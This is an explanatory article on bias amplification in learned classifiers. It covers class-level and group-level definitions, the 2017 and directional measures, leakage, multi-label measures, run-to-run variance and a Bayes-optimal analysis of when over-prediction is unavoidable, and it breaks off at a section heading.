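# Bias amplification in learned classifiers and its reduction by influence-based feature removal

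## Background: classifiers, features and amplified bias

Bias amplification is the tendency of a trained model to make predictions that are more skewed than the data it learned from. The best-known case involves photographs of cooking in the imSitu dataset, which labels each image with an activity and the people and things involved, including an "agent" who performs the activity. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that the agent was a man in 33% of the training images of cooking and a woman in the rest. They trained a model to predict activities and participants together. When they ran it on new images, men filled only 16% of the agent roles in its predictions for cooking.

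The paper's abstract gives these figures as 33% and 68%, which are roughly the gaps between the women's share and the men's before and after training. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) instead gives ratios of the same shares, with women twice as likely as men to be the cook in the data and five times as likely in the predictions.

Cooking was not a freak result. Across 212 activities, the mean amplification was five percentage points, although fewer than half of the activities showed any. Strongly skewed activities tended to get worse: men made up 88% of the agents for "tuning" in the training data and all of them in the predictions. (Gender here means what annotators perceived, in two categories.)

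A model that reproduced the proportions in its training data would have put men in a third of the cooking roles. The additional skew came from the model and how it learned, so a developer may be able to reduce it without collecting new data. This skew consists entirely of errors, so a classifier that made none would not amplify bias. Reducing amplification therefore does not have to lower accuracy, though it sometimes does.

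The 2017 model is long out of date, but the effect has since been found in quite different systems. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports it in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The models amplified the bias in their training data when they used many steps and weakened it when they used few. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) deals with the effect in the automated scoring of English learners. It also occurs in very simple models. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a logistic regression trained on data from COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Black individuals fell into the high-risk class at 2.07 times the rate of white individuals in the dataset, and at 2.66 times the rate in the model's predictions.

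### A linear classifier and its parts

Logistic regression is a linear classifier, and most of what follows rests on how such a classifier works. It receives each case as a list of numbers, the features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the intercept:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + intercept

(Machine-learning texts often call this constant the "bias", a term unrelated to skewed predictions.) Logistic regression then turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and a threshold turns the probability into a decision.

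Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter as an example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a filter has two features. The number of links in an email has weight 0.8, and a feature that equals 1 if the recipient has written to the sender before has weight −2. The intercept is −1. An email with three links from a stranger scores 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, which gives a spam probability of 0.80. The same email from someone the recipient has written to scores 1.4 − 2 = −0.6, a probability of 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter sends only the stranger's email to the spam folder.

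Raising the threshold to 0.9 lets both emails through. The filter now assigns fewer emails to the spam class, although its weights haven't changed. Lowering the intercept has the same effect. So a badly set threshold or intercept can make a classifier over-predict a class even when nothing is wrong with its features.

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found an example of this in the 2017 study's predictions on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, while the true share was 71.2%. When they adjusted the threshold so that the two shares matched on held-out data, measured amplification of the link between gender and objects fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The remedy that Zhao and colleagues had proposed, which adjusts the predictions to match the gender ratios of the training data, had only reduced it to 0.021. It therefore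 makes sense to check the threshold before attributing amplification to particular features.

Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent. The procedure starts from some initial weights and computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. For logistic regression, the shift in each weight is the value of its feature times the probability that the model gave to the wrong class times a step size. This follows from the gradient given by Koh and Liang (2017) in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

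If the email from the known correspondent was actually spam, the model gave the wrong class a probability of 0.65. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on links rises by 0.1 × 0.65 × 3, from 0.80 to 0.99, and the weight on earlier correspondence rises from −2 to about −1.94. The intercept also rises by about 0.06. The probability of spam for this email increases from 0.35 to 0.53, which changes the decision.

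Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, makes such corrections from one example or a small batch at a time. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, for instance, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on batches of 128 pictures and passed through the training set 500 times.

When a classifier gets a training example wrong, every feature with a non-zero value in that example receives part of the correction, even if it has little to do with the class. These accidental corrections tend to cancel over many examples, but may not when there are few. Leino and colleagues trace one form of over-prediction to this situation, in which gradient descent gives too much weight to weak features, those that predict the class poorly on their own.

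### Features inside a convolutional network

Pixels make poor features for a linear classifier, since no single pixel indicates cooking. A convolutional network computes better ones. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid produces a high number wherever a certain pattern occurs, such as an edge. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones and respond to larger and more complex patterns. The last internal units reduce the image to a list of numbers, called activations. The final layer is an ordinary linear classifier that uses those activations as its features.

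Leino and colleagues build their method on this view. They split a network into a feature extractor, which is all the layers up to and including the second-to-last, and a linear model on top. They trained one network, which uses the standard VGG16 design, to predict the label "attractive" for photographs of celebrities. Its second-to-last layer has 4,096 units, so the network can be treated as a linear classifier with 4,096 features.

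The cooking model had a similar structure. A VGG network supplied the features, and a linear layer computed a score for each activity and for each pairing of an activity with a participant, such as cooking with a woman as agent. The model then chose the combination with the best total score. The paired scores let the model use what it had learned about who usually cooks. This helps when the person in the picture is hard to make out, but it is also an obvious way for a stereotype to affect the prediction.

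Because the last layer is linear, a method that deletes features from a logistic regression can also delete units from a network by setting their final weights to zero. But units don't have names like "number of links", as input columns do, so finding out what a unit responds to takes separate work. The extractor also learned its features from the same skewed data, and zeroing a unit's final weights does not change the extractor.

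### Two things called bias amplification

"Bias amplification" refers to two quantities. Class-level bias amplification, written B, is the share of cases that a classifier assigns to a class minus the share that truly belong to it. For example, a spam filter that flags 30% of emails when 20% are spam has a B of 10 percentage points. Group-level bias amplification is a stronger link between a social group and a class in the predictions than in the true labels. Unlike B, it requires a protected attribute, which is a property such as gender or race that marks group membership.

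A classifier can have either without the other. Wang and Russakovsky imagine 80 pictures, 40 of women and 40 of men, in which 30 of the women and 10 of the men are painting. The table adds two invented classifiers for the same pictures.

| | Women labelled "painting" (of 40) | Men labelled "painting" (of 40) | Share labelled "painting" | Gap between women's and men's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
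| True labels | 30 | 10 | 50% | 50 points |
| Classifier that over-predicts painting | 34 | 14 | 60% | 50 points |
| Classifier that strengthens the gender link | 36 | 4 | 50% | 80 points |

The classifier that over-predicts painting has a B of 10 points, but it adds four painters to each group, so the gap between women and men does not change. The classifier that strengthens the gender link has a B of zero. It wrongly labels six women as painters and six men as non-painters, and these errors cancel in the total, so an auditor who looked only at the overall share would pass it.

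The literature does not always distinguish the two definitions. Leino and colleagues say that they use the term in the sense of the 2017 paper, yet their definition is the class-level one and contains no groups. The two definitions are similar in the cooking example if one treats "woman" as the class and considers only pictures of cooking. They differ when the class is an activity and the classifier does not predict gender, as in the table. *Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) cites both kinds of work under a single description, whereas Wang and Russakovsky list the measure without groups separately, as do Hall and colleagues.

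A method that searches for the features whose removal brings B closest to zero will therefore find nothing to fix in the classifier that strengthens the gender link. When such a method succeeds on the celebrity photographs, it corrects how often the network labels a photograph "attractive", but this does not show whether the network's errors fall more heavily on one group.

A classifier can be unfair even if it does not amplify bias. A perfect classifier for the 80 pictures would still label three times as many women as men "painting", because that is what the pictures contain. Where the labels record past injustice, matching them may be the wrong goal. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS's risk predictions and found group-level amplification close to zero at almost every threshold, but a large racial disparity in the rate of false alarms (people rated high-risk who did not reoffend). Their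 result also casts doubt on a claim in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, which infers from its own logistic regression that COMPAS probably increases the bias in its data at least as much as that model does. The two papers measure disparity differently, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a measurement of the tool's own predictions is better evidence than an inference from another model.

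### Two things called influence

"Influence" is ambiguous as well, and the confusion is easy to fall into because both meanings involve derivatives.

Feature influence is the effect of a feature on the output of a trained model. In a linear model, it equals the feature's weight. For example, if one more link raises the spam score by 0.8, the influence of the link count is 0.8. In a neural network, a unit's effect can vary between inputs, so *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) averages it over a chosen set of inputs, such as all pictures of one class.

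The influence of a training example is its effect on the trained model. Koh and Liang ask how the model would differ if the example had been missing from the training data. In the spam filter, the misclassified email pushed the weight on links upwards, so without it that weight would probably have been lower. Retraining the model once for every example would take far too long, so Koh and Liang estimate the result with a training-data influence function, a formula from statistics. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining.

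Feature influence and training-example influence lead to different repairs. If a feature is at fault, one can set its weight to zero without changing the training data. If training examples are at fault, one can delete them or give them less weight, then retrain. The removal method that Leino, Black and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2019 ranks features by their influence. Its term "influence-directed" resembles Koh and Liang's "influence functions", but those measure the influence of training examples.

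### The order of the work

Someone who suspects that a classifier amplifies bias must first measure the amplification separately at the class level and the group level, since either can hide the other, and then judge how much of it is avoidable. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given data distribution, can over-predict the more common class when the features carry little information, and any correction then reduces accuracy. Leino and colleagues prove this for a simple family of distributions.

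If a better classifier is possible, the next step is to look for the cause of the skew, which could be the threshold, a set of features, or a set of training examples. Removal comes after that, because deleting features without a diagnosis may discard useful information and leave the source of the skew in place. The whole measurement then has to be repeated on data not used to choose what to remove, and it should cover more than the number the repair was meant to lower. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of Equalizer, an image-captioning model designed to choose gendered words more accurately. In several pictures, it corrected the word for the person but made new, stereotyped mistakes about the rest of the scene.

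## Measuring bias amplification

### Errors that cancel

Leino and colleagues define class-level bias amplification for a classifier h that gives each case x a label of 1 or 0, where y is the true label:

B = E[h(x) − y]

E stands for the average over all the cases the classifier might face. In practice, one averages over a test set. For a spam filter, h(x) − y is +1 when a legitimate email lands in the spam folder (a false positive), −1 when spam reaches the inbox (a false negative) and 0 when the filter is right. B is therefore the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives, both counted out of all cases:

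B = FP − FN

The error rate is FP + FN, so B cannot exceed it but can be far smaller. Suppose 20% of all email is spam and a filter flags a random 20% of messages. On average, it wrongly flags 16% of all email and misses spam that makes up another 16%, so its error rate is 32% and its B is zero.

B is much more useful alongside accuracy, because the two together give the shares of cases that are false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). If a filter is 85% accurate and has a B of 10 points, FP + FN is 15% and FP − FN is 10%, so FP is 12.5% and FN is 2.5%. Comparing B with the size of the class also helps. A B of one point hardly matters for a class that covers half the cases, but it doubles the apparent size of a class that covers 1% of them.

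A single trained model can over-predict a class because of the particular examples it was trained on. Leino and colleagues therefore reserve the term "systematic bias" for a learning procedure whose B differs from zero on average over many training samples. Testing for systematic bias requires training more than one model.

B ignores groups, but nothing stops an auditor from computing it separately for each group. *BRIDGE the Gap* does this for software that grades students' science answers. Its measure of group-level amplification is B among students who are not English learners minus B among those who are, where the class is "gets the top score". Written out as errors, this is

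[FP(non-learners) − FP(learners)] + [FN(learners) − FN(non-learners)]

The gap grows if the software gives undeserved top scores mostly to non-learners, or withholds deserved ones mostly from learners. With the 80 pictures of painters and non-painters, for example, the classifier that strengthens the gender link has a B of +15 points for women and −15 for men. These average to zero but differ by 30 points.

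### The 2017 measure

Zhao and colleagues did not start from errors when they measured amplification in 2017. They counted how often groups and activities occur together. Their bias score for an activity o and a group g is the share of the activity's participants who belong to the group:

b(o, g) = (count of o with g) / (count of o with any group)

They computed this score once from the training labels, written b\*, and once from the model's predictions on new images, written b̃. The mean amplification is

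(1/|O|) × Σ [b̃(o, g) − b\*(o, g)], summed over pairs with b\*(o, g) > 1/|G|

Here |O| is the number of activities and |G| the number of groups. With two genders, the condition keeps whichever gender has more than half of the activity in the training data. Women are the majority for cooking, and their share rose from 0.67 to 0.84, so cooking adds 0.17 to the sum.

The measure needs no true labels for the new images if those images come from the same distribution as the training images. But the model has to predict gender as well as the activity, which most classifiers don't do.

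The condition b\* > 1/|G| causes worse trouble. Wang and Russakovsky constructed a case in which it picks the wrong group. A model predicts everyone's group correctly, labels all of group 1 negative and labels all of group 2 positive:

| | Group 1 (90 people) | Group 2 (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 60 | 10 |
| Truly positive | 30 | 20 |
| Share truly positive | 33% | 67% |
| Share predicted positive | 0% | 100% |

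Members of group 2 are twice as likely to be positive, and the model has turned this tendency into an absolute rule, which is about as much amplification as the data allow. However, group 1 is three times as large, so it accounts for 30 of the 50 true positives, a share of 0.6. Because this share exceeds one half, the measure treats being positive as a group 1 trait. Group 1 accounts for none of the 30 predicted positives, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which would normally mean that the model had greatly reduced the bias.

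The same thing happened with real data. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the training images with ovens. The 2017 measure therefore counts ovens as biased toward men, although men are under-represented in those images relative to their share of the dataset. The model predicted men with ovens even less often, and the measure gave it a score of −0.10.

The measure can also give different scores to models that make the same number of mistakes. Suppose one group of 50 has 40 positives and another group of 50 has 10. A model that misses all ten positives in the second group scores 0.2, while one that labels all ten negatives in the first group as positive scores 0.033. Each model makes ten mistakes and widens the gap in positive rates between the groups from 60 to 80 percentage points.

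### The directional measure

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement compares rates within groups. They call the protected attribute A and the class to predict T, for "task". The calculation has two parts for each group a and class t.

The first is an indicator, y, which is 1 if the group and the class occur together more often than they would if unrelated, meaning P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and 0 otherwise. This test accounts for the size of each group, so it gives the right result for the ovens. In practice, y comes from the training labels and everything else comes from the test set.

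The second is the change, Δ, which comes in two versions:

- attribute-to-task: Δ = P(model predicts t, given that the person is in a) − P(t is true, given that the person is in a)
- task-to-attribute: Δ = P(model predicts a, given that t is true) − P(a is true, given that t is true)

The score is the average, over all pairs of group and class, of

y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ)

The second term flips the sign for pairs that occur together less often than expected by chance, so a drop for such a pair correctly counts as amplification.

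In the example with 90 and 30 people, group 1 and the positive class occur together in 30 of 120 cases, or 0.25. If they were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75 × 0.417 = 0.31. So y is 0 for group 1. Its positive rate changes from 1/3 to 0, which gives Δ = −1/3, and the flipped sign makes this +1/3. Group 2 has y = 1, and its rate rises from 2/3 to 1, another +1/3. The average is +0.33, where the older measure gave −0.6. Task-to-attribute amplification is zero because the model got every group right. (B, for comparison, is −17 points, since the model labels 30 people positive when 50 are.)

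With two groups and one class, the attribute-to-task score is half the change in the gap between the groups. In the example, the gap went from 33 to 100 points. *BRIDGE the Gap* reports the whole change, so its figure is twice as large as Wang and Russakovsky's would be for the same predictions. The two models with ten mistakes each now receive the same score, 0.1.

The score can miss a link that the model creates itself. If a group and a class are exactly unrelated in the training data, y is 0 for both groups. If the model then raises one group's rate by 20 points and lowers the other's by 20, it has created a link, but the two terms cancel and the score is zero. Tokas (2024), in *DPA*, argues more generally that some measures that count co-occurrences fail on balanced datasets.

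### Which prediction is at fault

The two directions are useful because they point to different repairs. In COCO's training images, men made up 70% of the people shown with keyboards, but in the 2017 model's predictions they made up 83%. Wang and Russakovsky's breakdown of the predictions shows that the gender predictor caused this amplification. In images that contained a keyboard, the model predicted "man" 78% of the time, when the true figure was 70%. It did not overpredict keyboards in images of men, since keyboards were present in 0.32% of those images and the model predicted them in only 0.20%. Work on the object detector would therefore not have helped.

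A classifier that doesn't predict gender has no task-to-attribute amplification, and Wang and Russakovsky doubt that many applications need such predictions. The two scores also move independently. When Wang and Russakovsky masked the people in COCO images, for instance, one score rose and the other fell. They advise against comparing the sizes of the two scores, or comparing scores from different datasets. The term "attribute-to-task" describes which quantity one conditions on and does not establish a cause.

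The keyboard result was part of a wider tendency to over-predict men, with a B of 4.4 points for the class "man" across COCO as a whole. Men were the majority for 86.6% of the objects in the training data, so extra predictions of "man" raise the 2017 score for most objects at once, whatever the model has learned about keyboards or ovens.

This explains why correcting the threshold cut the amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own remedy, corpus-level constraints, cut it to 0.021. To find the new threshold, Wang and Russakovsky took the share p of men in the training data, ranked N validation images by the model's score for "man", and counted the top N × p as men. Much of what had looked like a stereotype about objects was general over-prediction of men. The 0.001 is an average over 66 objects, so amplification may have fallen for some and risen for others. Wang and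 Russakovsky therefore recommend reporting the score for each pair.

### Leakage

A model can match every count and still carry more information about gender than it should. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measures this with a second classifier, called an attacker, which tries to guess the gender of the person in an image from only a list of labels, such as "plate, fork, cup".

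Dataset leakage is the accuracy of an attacker trained to predict gender from the true labels. Model leakage is the accuracy of a separate attacker that predicts gender from the model's outputs. Both attackers use data with equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

Subtracting the true labels' leakage directly from the model's leakage would understate amplification, because the model's random mistakes hide gender. The researchers therefore flip true labels at random until their F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives, matches that of the model's predictions. Amplification is the model's leakage minus the leakage from these altered labels. The results below are for models that did not predict gender. "Balanced" means that the researchers discarded images until each label occurred about equally often with men and women.

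| Training data | Leakage from true labels | Leakage from damaged labels | Leakage from model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

Balancing the data removed almost all the gender information from the labels but did not change amplification. Wang and colleagues suggest that unlabelled features are responsible. For example, a dataset may show equal numbers of men and women cooking, while children appear in many of the cooking pictures without a label. If the model learns to associate children with cooking, and children appear more often with women overall, it will predict cooking too often for women, a bias that counting the labelled objects would not reveal in advance.

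The corpus-level constraints also performed worse by this method. On COCO, they had roughly halved the 2017 score, but leakage amplification rose from 12.9 to 13.2.

The exact figures warrant some caution. The attacker on the model receives raw scores, which carry more information than the yes-or-no labels given to the attacker on the dataset, so part of the difference in leakage may come from the format. Raw scores also don't depend on the threshold, so the threshold correction could not have changed leakage measured this way. Each leakage figure is a lower bound, because a better attacker might recover more. The choice of attacker did not matter much, as the estimate for COCO stayed between 68.5% and 71.0% with different network sizes and amounts of training data.

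Leakage gives one number for all classes, so it does not show which classes have the problem. It also does not show the direction of the amplification. Tokas proposes a directional version that measures the relative change in how predictable one variable is from the other. In tests on COMPAS, COCO and imSitu, Tokas reports that this version depends less on the attacker and works on both balanced and unbalanced data.

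### Combinations of labels

In imSitu, men are the majority of people unloading things and of people indoors, but women are the majority of people unloading things indoors. The men unloading things are mostly outside with packages, while the women are inside with laundry or dishes. Measuring bias one label at a time does not reveal this reversal, and 78.8% of COCO images have more than one label.

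*Men Also Do Laundry* extends both the 2017 measure and the directional one to every combination of labels that occurs in the data. To show why combinations matter, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang divided the handwritten digits of MNIST into two arbitrary groups and turned some corner pixels white, so that each pixel was equally common in both groups but certain pairs were not. One pair belonged to the same group 80% of the time in the training data and 99% of the time in the predictions. The single-label scores were all 0.0. The extended 2017 measure gave 9.2 (on a scale multiplied by 100), but the extended directional scores were only 0.3 and 0.2.

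They also replaced each difference with its absolute value, so that increases and decreases no longer cancel. In one of their models, the changes for two pixels were +0.61 and −0.60, and the signed average was close to zero. On a version of imSitu balanced for single labels, task-to-attribute amplification was 0.7 with signed differences and 11.9 with absolute values.

When the signs are dropped, a model that weakens a stereotype scores the same as one that strengthens it by the same amount. Random errors also no longer average out, and rare combinations produce many of them. A combination enters the calculation if it occurs just once with a group in the training and test sets, and a share based on one or two images is very unstable. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) found that the variance of the multi-label measure rose above 850 when 99% of the training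 data followed the biased pattern. It proposes an alternative that uses only counts from the test set and limits the weight of rare groups. As the skew grew from 90% to 99%, this measure's score for an ordinary model rose steadily from 0.27 to 1.08.

A method can appear to reduce bias amplification when measured on single labels but increase it when measured on combinations of labels. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, the corpus-level constraints moved the 2017 single-label score on imSitu from 2.5 to −1.4, which is closer to zero, but nearly doubled the task-to-attribute score over combinations, from 20.6 to 40.7.

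### How much of a score is chance

Two models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, can be equally accurate but differ considerably in bias. Training with an ordinary loss function optimizes for accuracy and does not constrain the models to match in other respects.

Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each to recognise whether celebrities were young or had big noses. The designs ranked consistently on average precision, a measure of accuracy. But their 95% intervals for attribute-to-task amplification overlapped, so the experiment did not show which design was fairer. When they varied how strongly gender correlated with the label in the training data, the differences were large enough to detect. They also reviewed 48 fairness papers from three leading conferences and found that 25 reported fairness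 results without error bars.

Later work supports this. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that the seed affected group fairness in image classifiers more than any of the training settings tested. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes 25 copies of the language model BERT, trained from scratch with identical settings except for the seed. Fairness varied so much among them that the researchers who trained them questioned the value of common debiasing methods.

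The automated grading study used BERT to grade answers to five questions from California's eighth-grade science test on a scale from 0 to 2. To account for variation between runs, it repeated the training with ten seeds for each question. Averaged over the ten runs, the model widened the gap in top scores between English learners and other students by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the question, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the existing gap. For the question with the smallest effect, the mean was 0.73 points and the standard deviation between runs was 0.66, so a single run could easily have shown no amplification. Over ten runs, the amplification was statistically significant for all five questions.

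Small groups also make bias hard to measure, and running more seeds doesn't fix this. A typical smaller question has about 200 answers from English learners, and an ordinary test set would contain three or fewer of their top-scoring answers. *BRIDGE the Gap* therefore uses questions with around 200,000 answers each. It trains on 1% of the training portion to imitate scarce data, but keeps the test set large.

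For B there is a simple formula for the uncertainty that comes from the test set. Since h(x) − y is always −1, 0 or +1, the standard error for n independent test cases is

√((FP + FN − B²) / n)

With 1,000 cases, a 20% error rate and B near zero, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the 95% interval extends about 2.8 points either way. A measured B of 2 points on such a test set could well be due to chance. The formula treats the trained model as fixed, so variation between seeds adds further uncertainty. If the training procedure is deterministic, Wang and Russakovsky suggest resampling the test set or changing the split between training and test data.

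### When the reference point is wrong

Error bars don't help if the test images themselves distort the result. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four popular image collections, including COCO with gender labels. A simple classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time. A model that treats pictures of men and women differently may therefore be responding to the objects around them.

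They then altered the pictures in ways that left the person's gender as recognisable as before, and tested vision-language models from 2023 and 2024. The score was the difference between men and women in how often a model answered "yes" to questions such as whether the person could become a teacher. Masking 10% of the objects changed LLaVA-OneVision's score by 20% on average, and slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on COCO. Masking objects also moved Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased on one benchmark. Percentage changes can be large just because the original score is small, so the changes in ranking are more worrying. Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing such sensitivity figures next to the bias score. Their scores do not measure amplification, but amplification scores on the same images have the same problem, because they do not separate a response to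 gender from a response to things that correlate with it.

Some measures of bias amplification in image captions first turn the captions into numbers with a sentence encoder. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites evidence that one such measure gives inconsistent results with different encoders, and proposes a directional measure for captions instead.

Some tasks have no true labels. Wang and Russakovsky gave a language model sentences about 32 occupations and had it fill in the pronoun. Its task-to-attribute amplification was 0.137 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to counts from Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US employment statistics. The model's outputs were the same in all three comparisons, so whether it amplified bias depended entirely on the choice of reference, which is a judgement about what the model is for.

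COMPAS has true labels of a sort, yet its risk scores show almost no amplification and very unequal false-positive rates for the two racial groups studied. To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and the tool flags 50, of whom 30 reoffend and 20 don't. In another group of 100, 20 reoffend, and the tool flags 20, of whom 12 reoffend and 8 don't. The tool flags each group at its true rate of reoffending, so B and amplification are zero. But among people who don't reoffend, it flags 20 of 50 (40%) in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second.

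Amplification measures compare rates of positive predictions with rates of positive labels, so false positives and false negatives can offset each other within each group. A classifier can therefore show no amplification and still wrongly flag people. The labels are also doubtful because they typically come from arrest records, which reflect where and whom the police arrest.

### Choosing a measure

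The 2017 measure is still useful for comparison with older results. For new work, the choice depends on the question:

| Question | Measure | What it requires | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier assign a class too often? | B, together with accuracy | True class labels | Differences between groups |
| Do the predictions link a class to a group more strongly than the labels do? | Attribute-to-task amplification, for each pair | True class and group labels | Unequal error rates; new links in balanced data |
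| Does the model guess people's group from what surrounds them? | Task-to-attribute amplification | The same labels, and a model that predicts groups | Errors in predicting the class |
| Do the outputs reveal the group more than they should? | Leakage, adjusted for accuracy | True class and group labels, and a trained attacker | Which class is responsible |
| Does the skew appear only when labels occur together? | Multi-label amplification | Many examples of each combination | Whether a link grew or shrank |
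| Do mistakes fall more heavily on one group? | False-positive and false-negative rates by group | True class and group labels | Whether the model or the data caused the gap |

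## Judging whether amplification in a linear model can be avoided

Even the Bayes-optimal classifier can over-predict the more common class, so a high B is not always a fault. In other cases the skew comes from a poor fit, and removing it makes the classifier more accurate. B alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Leino and colleagues calculate the best classifier's B in a simple setting, where any B beyond this must come from training.

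### How the best classifier over-predicts

A share p of all cases belongs to class 1, the more common class. Within each class, every feature has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Its mean may differ between the classes, but its variance is the same in both. The features are independent given the class. Among spam emails, for example, knowing the number of links would not help you predict the length.

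The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the more probable class for each case. Take a single feature x with means μ₁ and μ₀ and variance σ². The log of the ratio between the two normal densities at x is

(μ₁ − μ₀)x/σ² − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²)

This is linear in x, because equal variances make the x² terms cancel. Independence lets us add up these expressions over all features. Adding the log odds of the classes themselves, L = log(p/(1 − p)), then gives the log odds that the case belongs to class 1. The result is the score of a linear classifier with

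wⱼ = (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)/σⱼ²

intercept = −½ Σ wⱼ(μ₁ⱼ + μ₀ⱼ) + L

It predicts class 1 when the score is above zero.

The next step is to find how the scores spread out in each class. This depends on the Mahalanobis distance D, which measures how far apart the class means are relative to the spread of the features:

D² = Σ (μ₁ⱼ − μ₀ⱼ)²/σⱼ²

A sum of independent normal variables is itself normal. Putting the class means into the score gives an average of D²/2 + L for class 1 and −D²/2 + L for class 0. The variance is Σ wⱼ²σⱼ², which equals D², so the standard deviation is D in both classes. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the classifier assigns class 1 to

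- a share Φ(D/2 + L/D) of the cases that belong to class 1
- a share Φ(−D/2 + L/D) of the cases that belong to class 0

Weighting these shares by the size of each class and subtracting the true share p gives

B = p × Φ(D/2 + L/D) + (1 − p) × Φ(−D/2 + L/D) − p

This is a slightly rearranged form of Proposition 1 from Leino and colleagues. B depends only on p and D, so the number of features and their individual means and variances matter only through D.

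Suppose three quarters of cases belong to class 1 and D is 1. Then L = log 3 = 1.10. The classifier predicts class 1 for Φ(1.60) = 94.5% of the cases in class 1 and Φ(0.60) = 72.5% of those in class 0. Overall it predicts class 1 for 89% of cases, so B is 14 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for other values of D. Its last column shows the accuracy after moving the intercept until B is zero.

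| D (with p = 0.75) | Share predicted as class 1 | B | Accuracy | Accuracy with B forced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 3.6 points | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 14.0 points | 77.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 23.8 points | 75.1% | 68.8% |

At D = 0.5, the features are so uninformative that the best classifier almost always predicts class 1. It is barely more accurate than a rule that ignores the features and always predicts class 1, which would be right 75% of the time and have a B of 25 points.

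### What it costs to correct

The last column is never higher than the one before it because lowering the intercept changes some of the Bayes-optimal classifier's predictions from class 1 to class 0. Each of these cases was more likely than not to belong to class 1, so the change creates more errors than it removes. This holds for a Bayes-optimal classifier on any distribution.

The skew arises when the classifier turns probabilities into decisions. The probabilities average exactly p, so they contain no amplification at the class level. But a threshold of 0.5 treats a probability of 0.6 like one of 0.99, and when D is small, nearly all cases fall on the same side of the threshold. A bank would therefore avoid this problem if it estimated its losses by adding up predicted probabilities of default instead of counting the customers labelled as defaulters.

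Whether amplification is unavoidable also depends on which features the model is given. Adding a feature that separates the classes better raises D, which can both reduce B and improve accuracy.

When p is 0.5, L is zero, so the two kinds of error are equally common at every distance and B is zero even if the features are nearly useless. Balanced data is therefore convenient for experiments, since any systematic B measured on it must come from training.

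The result depends on the assumption of equal variances. Suppose that two equally common classes have the same mean on one feature, but the standard deviation is 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. The best rule assigns class 1 to values more than 1.36 from the mean. It misclassifies 17% of class 0 and 50% of class 1, so its B is −16 points. A linear classifier can apply this rule if it receives x² as a feature. Balanced classes therefore don't guarantee that a good classifier has a B of zero.

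### Four real datasets

Leino and colleagues compared the formula with four datasets from the public UCI repository. They used Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that estimates each feature's mean and variance and treats the features as independent given the class. The "formula" columns in the table show the values that the proposition implies for the reported p and D.

| Dataset | p | D | B, measured | B, formula | Accuracy, measured | Accuracy, formula |
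|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 0.56 | 1.87 | 4 points | 1 point | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Breast cancer | 0.63 | 1.81 | 2 points | 3 points | 94.2% | 82.7% |
| Drug consumption | 0.78 | 0.86 | 12 points | 17 points | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Pima diabetes | 0.66 | 1.15 | 8 points | 9 points | 79.9% | 74.7% |

(The paper prints the measured values of B as fractions under a percent sign.)

The formula identifies the two datasets with large skews, but it does not show that those skews are unavoidable. On the drug data, always predicting the majority class would be right 78% of the time, more often than the trained classifier was. The trained classifier was therefore not Bayes-optimal, so the proposition does not apply to it. On the breast cancer data, no classifier could reach 94.2% accuracy if the assumptions held and D were 1.81, so either the assumptions fail or D is not 1.81. These were also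 favourable cases, because Leino and colleagues chose datasets that roughly met the independence assumption and on which naive Bayes had beaten logistic regression.

### Many weak features and little data

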